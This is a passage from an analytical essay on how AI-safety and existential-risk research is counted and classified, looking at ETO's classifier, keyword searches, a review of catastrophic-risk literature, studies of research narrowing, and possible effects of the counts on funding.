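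ETO defines the literature it counts more broadly than the other project does. The prominent clusters in its earlier report include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning. Research on several of these subjects was already well established in 2017, so a jump in work on advanced AI would raise ETO's total by a smaller percentage. ETO's classifier, built on the vocabulary of early 2023, may also miss some of the newer work. The published totals aren't enough to separate these explanations, because nobody has reported the classifier's recall by year.

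Counts can also change for reasons unrelated to the research or its definition. ETO reported that 30% of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, had an American author. Its newer country tables give 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, because the field was growing. The drop probably comes from ETO's October 2025 data update. A reader who compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that American safety research was shrinking.

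A mapping of safety research at leading AI companies shows how a search can miss clearly relevant work. Its compilers searched arXiv for keywords in titles and searched the companies' websites for linked papers. A reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability work found that the list missed about half of it. The compilers replied that most of the missing papers had appeared in neither search, and acknowledged this as a limitation. They declined to add the papers because doing so for only one company would make the comparison between companies inconsistent.

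That was a defensible choice for a comparison, but it left a known gap in the published list. The language model, GPT-4o, only sorted papers that the searches had found, so it did not cause these omissions. People reviewed its categories.

### Catastrophic-risk research

Jehn and colleagues provide the best evidence on existential-risk research. The number of documents rose from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Papers on the field's foundations and on governance dominated from 2000 to 2010. Research then spread more evenly across subjects such as climate change, pandemics and food security, and diversified a little further in the most recent years.

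They stress that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the set of documents containing their two search phrases. Their introduction mentions researchers who study similar dangers under the terms "tipping points", "systemic risk" or "polycrisis". The review would miss a paper that used only those terms, so the field may have diversified more than the review shows. The phrases also bring in work unrelated to catastrophes, since "existential risk" can refer to a patient's illness.

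The team removed that work by hand. They read lists of titles and abstracts and dropped eight clusters that a majority of them judged irrelevant, then three more that contained very few relevant documents. They kept a cluster on transhumanism, the idea of using technology to enhance human beings. They note that this subject doesn't directly concern understanding or managing catastrophic risks, but many of its papers discuss human extinction or AI, and several early existential-risk researchers had ties to the movement. The field's history therefore still affects its boundary here, although no classifier was involved.

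Most of the newer clusters cite the founding works, probably for their definitions. The new subjects in the field seem to have joined it partly by adopting its original vocabulary, and a keyword search or a classifier needs that vocabulary to recognise them.

### Narrowing without a classifier

Two studies have found narrowing in research that involves AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. They compared equal-sized samples of AI and non-AI papers in SPECTER2's embedding space and found that the spread of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. Scientists who used AI nevertheless published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

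This is only an analogy for literature screening, because the AI in these papers analysed proteins, materials or medical images and did not choose what scientists read. Hao and colleagues attribute the concentration mainly to the availability of data, which draws AI work to subjects that already have plenty of it. The measure could also explain part of the gap, because papers that use similar methods share vocabulary and citations and so may be closer together in the embedding space.

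*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) found that the diversity of topics in arXiv's AI papers had stagnated. Research involving private companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. The paper offers economic explanations. Once a method such as deep learning attracts hardware, software and skilled people, it becomes cheaper for the next researcher to use, and few people gain personally from preserving alternatives.

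Neither study tests whether classifiers freeze a field, but both show that a field can narrow for other reasons. If a bibliography became less varied, that alone would not show that its classifier was responsible. Identifying the cause would require comparing the bibliography with a wider sample of research from the same years.

### Effects on funding and policy

No published source appears to document a grant, budget or regulation that resulted from any of these counts. ETO designs the Map of Science for policymakers as well as researchers. An analysis based on an earlier set of clusters compared the AI research funded by agencies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan. This analysis is evidence that people use such maps to study funding, but not that funders changed anything in response.

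The conference count comes closest to giving advice. Its compilers conclude that people trying to build the field should focus on the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work instead of only increasing the number of papers. That advice depends on how broad the rubric is, because a narrower one would include fewer outside papers and might make recruitment look more urgent.

If a publication count did influence funding, much of the effect could come through one organisation. The safety papers at the three conferences credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, 120 times, compared with ten for the next largest philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving's staff could say whether they have used such counts to decide what to support. To look for an effect on public policy, a researcher could search government documents for decisions that cite ETO's figure of 2%.
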